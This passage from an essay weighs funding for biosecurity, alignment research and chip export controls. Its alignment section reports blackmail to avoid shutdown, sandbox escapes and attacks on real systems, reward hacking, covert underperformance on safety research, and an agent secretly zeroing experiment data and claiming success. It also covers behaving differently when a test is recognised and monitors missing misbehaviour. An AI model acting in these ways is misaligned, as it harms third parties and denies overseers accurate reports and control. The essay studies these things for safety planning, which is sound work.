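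A country can stockpile respirators much faster than it can refit its buildings. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 million people have to keep working during a severe pandemic to supply food, power, water and medical care. At $40 for each reusable respirator with spare filters, equipping them would cost $2 billion, or $200 million a year if the respirators last ten years. The stockpile could keep these services from collapsing and so prevent many additional deaths, though it would not stop the pandemic.

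The stockpile's value compared with alignment research depends mostly on how much biological risk there is to remove. The superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that engineered pathogens would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. At Sempere's median estimate for technical AI safety research, $2 billion removes 0.74 percentage points of existential risk, so the stockpile would have to eliminate nearly all of the 0.8% to match it. At his mean estimate, which is better for comparing budgets, even eliminating all of it would not be enough. If $2 billion of research instead performed as in Rethink Priorities' scenario 7, the stockpile would only have to remove 0.14 points, or 18% of the biological risk.

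A screening law would need to achieve much less. If passing and enforcing it cost $100 million, also an invented figure, it would have to remove about 5% of the 0.8% risk to match Sempere's median and 17% to match his mean. These comparisons make the biological measures look better than they are, because a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is less severe than an existential catastrophe, and some engineered pandemics would not involve AI. The screening law still looks like a serious competitor to alignment research, but the stockpile does only if biological risk is higher than the superforecasters think or alignment research achieves less than Sempere estimates.

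### When the attacker is an AI

Some of these defences would also hinder a hostile AI system, because a biological weapon requires physical materials. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Moulange asks where even a superintelligence would get the DNA. If it had to order from a supplier, screening could block the order, and the supplier could use an older, trusted AI model to help recognise dangerous orders. The system would also need a laboratory and people or robots to do the work. Limits on unsupervised access to automated laboratories would therefore protect against both human and AI attackers.

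The system might avoid these controls by deceiving people who already have access. Moulange compares this to the Soviet biological weapons programme, where many scientists believed they were working on vaccines. An AI system that a pharmaceutical company uses for drug research might also have resources closer to a state's than a terrorist's. In that case, screening customers would do little, and the company would depend on technical alignment and its own controls over the system.

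Masks and filters would work against an airborne pathogen whether a person or a hostile AI released it. They do nothing against a disease that spreads through food or insects, or against an attack on crops. A hostile AI could also turn to cyberattacks or drones if defences against biological attack were strong.

### Who is paying for defences

Biosecurity still seems to have room for more money and people. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that the field has useful measures but lacks the teams to develop and deploy them. They also expect AI to help attackers faster than defenders, because AI models improve faster than physical infrastructure. They wrote the article to recruit people to the field, so they have a reason to emphasise the gaps. But the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also describes AI as shortening the time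 needed to develop biological capabilities that once required years of specialised expertise and costly laboratories.

The largest recent commitment comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of the AI company. Zaremba says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience. Over the longer term, it plans to spend a total of $25 billion on resilience, life sciences and curing diseases. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In biosecurity, it prioritises measures that work against many pathogens, including protective equipment and air cleaning.

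Zaremba does not say how much will go to biosecurity, but a quarter of the first $130 million would be about $32 million. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already in the field. If biosecurity already received $100 million (an invented figure), the extra $32 million would make the next dollar worth about a quarter less. If the longer-term programme added $500 million a year, the next dollar would be worth a sixth as much as before.

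Another donor can't conclude from this that alignment has become the better choice, because the Foundation is also paying for research on model safety. The better choice depends on which field's budget grows by the larger proportion. A $32 million grant would increase a $100 million budget by 32% but a $400 million budget by only 8%, so equal grants to both fields would reduce the smaller field's advantage.

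## Experiments and incident reports on technical alignment

The alignment side of the threshold formula depends on *a*, the share of loss-of-control risk that a given amount of spending removes. Researchers can't measure that share, but they can measure how often AI models misbehave in tests before and after a change in training. Since July 2026, they have also been able to study several real break-ins by AI agents.

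### Training against blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

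They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI that resists a similar temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated examples in which the AI also reasons openly about its values and obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

Another dataset did equally well with a twenty-eighth of the text. It consists of conversations in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the training looks quite different from the tests. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants it to have. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% without this revision.

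In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Greater capability can't explain these large effects, because each experiment gave the same starting model different training data. But a good score on a test doesn't always mean good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

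A fix can also hide a problem. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines common fixes, such as mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, which reduced or eliminated misbehaviour on the usual test questions. But models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when a user asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resemble the training data. Developers often train on a mixture of good and bad data, so a clean test result may only mean that the testers didn't try the prompts that trigger misbehaviour.

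Small improvements may not be real. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that a gap of 8.3 percentage points in one comparison shrank to 0.2 when the researchers measured both sides together. That 8.1-point error is larger than the 7-point fall from 22% to 15%, though much smaller than the fall to 1%.

### Models that recognise a test

The models in the blackmail experiments could not have read about the scenario, because Anthropic had finished their initial training before publishing it. They might still have guessed that such a contrived scenario was a test.

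In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) tried to measure how much a model's guess that it is being tested affects its behaviour. The experiment gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment belongs to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For the newer Fable 5.2, adding the line lowered the rate from 34% to 7%.

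With the line, which makes the test obvious, Fable 5.2 looks 46 points better than its predecessor, twice the 23-point improvement without it. The true improvement could be smaller than 23 points if Fable 5.2 sometimes suspects a test even without the line. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and its author calls it very tentative.

The same doubt applies to one of the best results any developer has published. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But the newsletter Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this limits what its own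 tests of Astra can show.

### The Gray Swan tracker

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of many developers' models. One of its benchmarks covers 20 models and 25 scenarios and measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

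| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

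The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The models also differ in size, age, and the tasks they trained on, so the gap does not measure the effect of alignment work alone. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of each other, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

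Training seems to affect how much models cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it examined in its own cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder, AISI attributes much of this behaviour to how developers train a model, including alignment training, and not only to capability. The rates in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* fit that view. Three successive OpenAI models, each run 475 times, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs. These differences are small enough to be chance, so cheating neither disappeared nor clearly grew as the models improved.

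Clearer instructions can also reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises with different wording. Explicit prohibitions and a warning about automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. That is a larger proportional fall than the one between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's tests, and it required no training. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the prompts made four models worse.

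To find out how much of the spread comes from alignment training, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it and test both versions on Gray Swan's scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues did this kind of comparison for blackmail, but outsiders can't do it for the closed models at the top of the table.

Rates for single agents may also be poor predictors of how groups behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

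A low rate of cheating by individual agents therefore offers limited protection. If each of 100 agents independently cheats 0.8% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 55%, and the others may then copy it. Vaid's experiments did not use the tracker's scenarios, so it is unknown how readily the tracker's best models would copy a cheat.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a group of this kind. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them offline. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have worked in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of them took part, and that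 their main motive seemed to be learning how the benchmark scored them.

Anthropic then reviewed records of 141,006 of its own test runs and, on 30 July, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

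Anthropic at first described these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had kept saying they were in a simulation. In September, it added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

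The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken by restarting it from points midway through the incident and editing what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned with a bias towards whatever interpretation let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign of concealment, coordination or goals beyond the exercise.

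Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case from AISI's tests in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, so a mistaken connection can't explain those actions.

| Incident | Configuration | Supervision | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | The sandbox did not contain them | Agents meant to be isolated could coordinate | Agents continued after noting that the attack was out of scope |
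| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a package to PyPI | Internet left open by mistake | No safeguards against cyberattacks | The model dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company that shares its fictional target's name | Internet left open by mistake | No safeguards against cyberattacks | The model knew the company was real but did not check its authorisation |
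| An internal Anthropic model breaks into outside accounts | Internet left open by mistake | No safeguards against cyberattacks | The model misread the evidence, then stopped when it realised its error |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | Access was deliberate | No safeguards against cyberattacks | The model took unauthorised actions |

In the cases with a faulty connection, harm required several failures at once. The chance of harm in a run is roughly

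chance of an open connection × chance that nothing blocks the attack × chance that the model attacks

Anthropic's simulated replication provides figures for the last factor. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. If those rates hold outside the simulation, the newer models cut the chance of harm by more than 60%. Reliable isolation, which is ordinary security engineering, would have prevented the incidents entirely, as Anthropic also believes. But an agent that books travel or updates a website needs the internet, so it can't be isolated from it.

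Supervision falls between technical alignment and non-technical measures. Anthropic's new live monitors, which count as technical alignment here, reliably caught the behaviour in tests. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Asking a model what it did is also unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

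The incidents also show that a rate means little unless the setting is known. According to TechSpot, the three incidents from July comprised six runs. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5's rate in the replication was 80%. The replication gave the model a task it could solve only by going out of bounds, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined such a task with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

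### Handing alignment research to AI

Developers hope that AI will do much of the future work on alignment, so that each dollar funds more of it, but that works only if the models try. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

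The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of the tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during reinforcement learning. The company did not find the exact cause.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) found more active sabotage in a simulated AI company. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove some of a model's ability to report on itself, and its managers overruled it. In one run, it then replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, reported success, and admitted this only when asked directly. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, though many interfered openly.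 The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in real laboratories.

The shortfall could considerably reduce the value of alignment funding. Completing 10% of items instead of 16% is a loss of three eighths. If AI does 80% of all safety research and its output falls by that much, the share of risk that the research removes each month (r in the formula for delay) falls from 2% to 1.4%, and a three-month delay is worth 0.25 points instead of 0.36. A laboratory might tolerate a visible shortfall, since it could assign more people, but a hidden one is worse because the laboratory might abandon a promising method that only seemed to fail, or trust a safety test that the model had quietly weakened.

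Overseeing AI models is also getting harder as they become more capable, a trend that OpenAI says it takes seriously.

### From a lower rate to a lower risk

None of these experiments shows how much the probability of catastrophe falls when a model misbehaves less often. The arithmetic depends heavily on how many chances AI systems have to cause one. If there are N independent chances and a system takes each with probability p, the probability of catastrophe is

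1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is 0.006% and training cuts it by 95%, about as much as the best training cut misbehaviour in the blackmail experiments. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 5.8% to 0.3% over 1,000 chances, but only from nearly 100% to 95% over a million. The chances are probably not independent, since copies of one model share its flaws. In that case, the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on whether training removed the underlying flaw or only its usual symptoms.

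A second difficulty is that the tests involve models that cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues say that present models are not capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks, and that nobody knows whether their methods will keep working. A rough estimate of a would therefore have to multiply four quantities:

fall in the test × share of the danger that comes from that kind of failure × share of the fall that lasts outside tests × share that lasts in more capable models

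The experiments provide a value for only the first quantity. With a fall of 95% and invented values of 20%, 50% and 30% for the other three quantities, a is about 2.9%. With the same fall and invented values of 5%, 20% and 10%, a is about 0.1%. Peralice's comparison suggests that the third quantity may be near 50%, but it covers only one task and two models.

In the first biosecurity example, b was 20% and c was 1%. With those values, biosecurity would come out ahead under the higher estimate of a if misuse is more than about a tenth as likely as loss of control. Under the lower estimate, it would come out ahead even with no risk of misuse. Laboratory results in biosecurity may not translate into lives saved either, but researchers can check part of that link using natural epidemics, while there has been no AI takeover to check the estimates of a against.

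### Research that companies would pay for anyway

Even with a correct value for *a*, a donor needs to know how much of the research companies would have funded anyway to estimate what a donation adds. Companies have a commercial reason to stop agents from deleting other people's files, because customers don't want agents that do this. If a company would have paid for 80% of the same research at about the same time, the higher estimate of the donor's effect falls from 2.9% to about 0.6%.

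A more serious objection is that alignment research may lead companies to release dangerous systems sooner. If a company releases a product as soon as it is reliable enough, research that improves reliability makes the release earlier but the released product no safer. One reply is that companies weigh reliability against speed, price and other qualities, so some of the improvement makes the released product safer. Another is that control over what a system tries to do reduces the danger directly, whatever the company's motives.

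The alignment programme in the earliest examples removed 0.30 points of risk. If companies used the whole improvement to release a dangerous system one month sooner, the programme would remove no risk, and the lost month of safety research would add 0.12 points when r is 2% and loss-of-control risk is 6 points. If they used half of the improvement that way, the programme would remove 0.15 points and add 0.06, a net reduction of 0.09. The case for funding it therefore depends on how companies make release decisions, which institutional redesign could change.

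Critics use the term "safetywashing" for work that presents ordinary capability progress as safety progress. For example, a model might score better on a safety test only because it understands the questions better. The blackmail experiments avoid this problem because they held the starting model fixed, but it is harder to rule out when a new model is compared with an old one, as with OpenAI's fall from 48% to 0%.

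Companies also have much less reason to fix failures that customers can't see. Customers complain about a deleted file, but they may not notice a hidden trigger or a quietly weakened safety experiment. Donors would probably add more by funding research on these hidden failures, or independent tests, than by paying for training that makes commercial agents more dependable.

How much such a donation adds also depends on the size of the field, which is hard to estimate. Sempere's range of 300 to 10,000 people is several years old and, at his cost per person, implies annual spending of $21 million to $1.5 billion, excluding the chips used for experiments. If Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule holds and doubling the budget would cut loss-of-control risk by 10%, an extra $10 million would cut it by 5.7% at the bottom of the range and by 0.1% at the top. How the field divides its work matters more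 than its total size, because research on hidden triggers does not become less neglected when thousands of people work on making products more reliable.

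## What chip controls have done so far

Unlike alignment training, which can change how a model behaves, compute supply chain controls limit who can build one. The United States has used these controls against China since at least 2019 and has restricted advanced chips in general since October 2022. The results so far are measured in numbers of chips and months of delay, and converting them into percentage points of risk takes several more steps.

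### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip begins as a silicon wafer. A lithography machine prints circuits on it with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which took decades to develop. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make the processors that Nvidia designs. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory layers that feed it data quickly. A factory packages the processors and memory together by mounting them side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Server makers build the finished chips into machines for data centres.

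A few firms dominate the early steps because a new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years of practice to run well. Customers prefer the manufacturer with the fewest defects, and their orders pay for its next generation of equipment. The research group Epoch AI treats three inputs as critical: TSMC's most advanced wafers, TSMC's chip packaging, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Step | Main suppliers | What a control can do | Main way around it |
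|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Hold back a country's own chip-making for years | Print in several passes on older machines |
| Chip factories | TSMC | Stop named companies from having their designs made | Front companies; domestic factories |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Cap the number of finished chips | Stockpiles, smuggling, slower memory |
| Packaging | TSMC | Cap the number and size of finished chips | Domestic packaging plants |
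| Finished chips | Nvidia | Deny them to particular buyers | Smuggling |
| Data centres | Large US cloud companies | Block rental, or set conditions on it | Renting through third countries |

Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect than controls on finished chips, but they are harder to evade. An EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs regular service from its maker, while chips are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase.

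The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has no EUV machines. According to Epoch AI, it fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density that TSMC offers Nvidia. Larger chips could make up for this, but they are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, recently cut the size of its processor dies from about 6.65 to 4 square centimetres. With an invented D of 0.2, that would raise the working share from 26% to 45%.

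Memory is the tighter limit at present. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. All 1.5 million together would have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's own 2026 output would equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. IFP's estimate, which Feith cites for the Hudson Institute, is only 1% to 2% of US output.

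### Four years of changing rules

The legal basis for the controls is a 2018 export law. The most important early measure was a restriction on ASML's EUV machines, according to Contrary Research. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within them, and Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth. The government later added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls, according to American Affairs.

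The rules then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences for AI chips across much of the world, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20. It dropped the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports. In December the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200. *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip the administration had ever approved for China. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed such sales case by case, with performance thresholds and shipment caps. Forkast reports that these conditions have made it commercially untenable for Nvidia to sell its most advanced hardware in China. Sellers must also show that exports will not reduce supply to US customers, according to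 Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

The November 2026 rule extends the controls to data centres abroad (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that they will be diverted to China, unless the chips are going to a data centre owned by a US company. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or face restrictions. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Some of these companies also develop leading AI models, so the rule's reach will depend on how well officials can separate ordinary business computing from model training.

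The rule also formally cancels the Biden-era one. In the almost two years when neither was in force, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to foreign data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Enforcement has been uneven too. The US Treasury Secretary said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with all the rules.

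### The June 2026 order

The government has also used export law to control AI models directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

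The government apparently believed that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replies that the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the order on Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

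Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was legally new. The January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

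The episode shows that a government can cut off a commercial model within hours. If Anthropic is right about the flaws, though, the order removed little misuse risk, because attackers could have used other models. It would also have protected poorly against loss of control, since Anthropic kept the weights and chips and could still run the models internally.

### How much computing power China has

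Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This figure combines two methods. The first starts with the chips described as diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, which are equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Discounting doubtful allegations and allowing for undetected smuggling brings the estimate to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000. It is somewhat reassuring that the two estimates are close, although they rely on some of the same news reports. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of diversion that becomes public. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates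 for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Trade records provide another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on which chips count. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of Epoch AI's world estimate of 20 million. Smuggling and rental may therefore more than double China's share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

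### The lag of Chinese models

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months.

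Other measures suggest a much smaller gap. On tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a 2.7% difference between the two countries' best models. But scores can understate the difference between two models when both can answer most of a test's questions. In CAISI's testing, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% on one well-known science test and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, yet across all the tests GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

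*美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis made its index more demanding in late October 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on the previous version and now ranks twelfth, with a score of 47 against the leader's 65.

Even an exact measure of China's lag would not show how much the controls contributed to it. Epoch AI's series starts after the first chip rule, so it has no baseline from before the controls, and nobody can observe how China would have done without them. American companies also have far more private investment and would probably lead anyway. The controls kept changing too, and chips that a company bought legally in 2024 still work today.

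Distillation hides part of the effect of chip controls by shortening Chinese companies' lag behind US companies. A company distills a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) cites a White House statement that the developer of Kimi K3 used such data, as well as banned American chips in Thailand. If US companies blocked distillation, the lag would grow without any change in chip policy. Chip scarcity may also have pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently, which would shorten the lag.

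### What might have happened without controls

The best estimates of what would have happened without the controls are about chips. Nvidia had 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, as Epoch AI notes, so Chinese companies would probably have kept buying large numbers of its chips. Using a model of Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories could not have replaced those chips. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its processors are much weaker.

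A rough calculation can convert chips into months. If capability depended on computing power alone, China's lag in years would be

ln(R)/ln(G)

where R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power and G is the factor by which the leaders' computing power grows each year. The customs-based shares give an R of 7.2. With an assumed G of 3, the lag would be about 22 months. The actual average is seven, so Chinese developers seem to make up about two thirds of the handicap through copying, efficiency and other means.

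If China would have had two to three times as much computing power without the controls, its lag would have been about 8 to 12 months shorter based on computing power alone. If developers would still have offset two thirds of any difference, the controls account for roughly 2.5 to 4 months of the seven-month lag. By the same reasoning, ending all smuggling would cut China's computing power by a third and add about 1.4 months to the lag. Both estimates assume a particular growth rate and constant offsetting, so they indicate only a plausible size for each effect.

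### Why controls weaken over time

A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If a dangerous capability needs ten times as much computing power as a group can obtain, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two-thirds every year, the group will reach the capability in about two years without buying another chip.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working through each problem. In another case, a new method of combining many attempts let a very small Chinese model match a larger OpenAI one. Tools and supporting software can add further capability at little cost, and anyone can copy them once the design is public.

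This extra work also uses chips, so a country that is short of them can run fewer AI agents at once. That could matter a great deal to a government that wants millions of automated researchers, but it matters much less to a terrorist group that needs one good answer.

The controls may also speed up China's own chip industry. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder described a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. China already wanted to lead the industry before the controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers. If Epoch AI's forecasts are right, China will not catch up before 2030. After that, Chinese lithography machines and Huawei's plan to stack layers of processor circuits could weaken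 the controls considerably.

### Checks built into chips

Governments could enforce the rules better if chips could prove where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and return it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the chip is at most

c × t/2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be there. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the key.

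News reports cited by Epoch AI say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Regular location checks would have revealed where the other 50,000 were, or at least that they had stopped responding.

Location checks are the closest to practical use. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips already contain a key that proves their identity, so the checks mainly require software, trusted servers and a rule that treats a chip's failure to respond as a violation. But a location check cannot identify the customer, so a chip in Thailand would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

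Limits built into chips could go further. Nvidia built a simple one into the H20 by deliberately making it less powerful. A more ambitious chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, or would be unable to join a very large cluster. Chips could also keep secure records of large training runs, so that inspectors could verify compliance with a treaty that caps training. These designs are much less ready, because they have to withstand tampering by an owner who has the chip for years, and a flaw might let an attacker disable many chips at once.

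The industry's rapid growth would help a new feature spread. Nvidia's 2026 output alone exceeds the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates already exist, so a feature in every chip made in a single year could soon cover about half of the world's AI computing power. The other half would remain unverified until those chips wore out or became obsolete.

### Which risks the controls reach

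The controls mainly give defenders more time to prepare for misuse. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, so anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Those safeguards were already weak. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that the model helped with hacking without objection. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, but an attacker can rent the necessary chips. If Chinese companies publish models six to eight months behind the American frontier, defenders have about that long to patch software or improve DNA screening after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. The controls lengthen this period only if American developers don't publish similar models.

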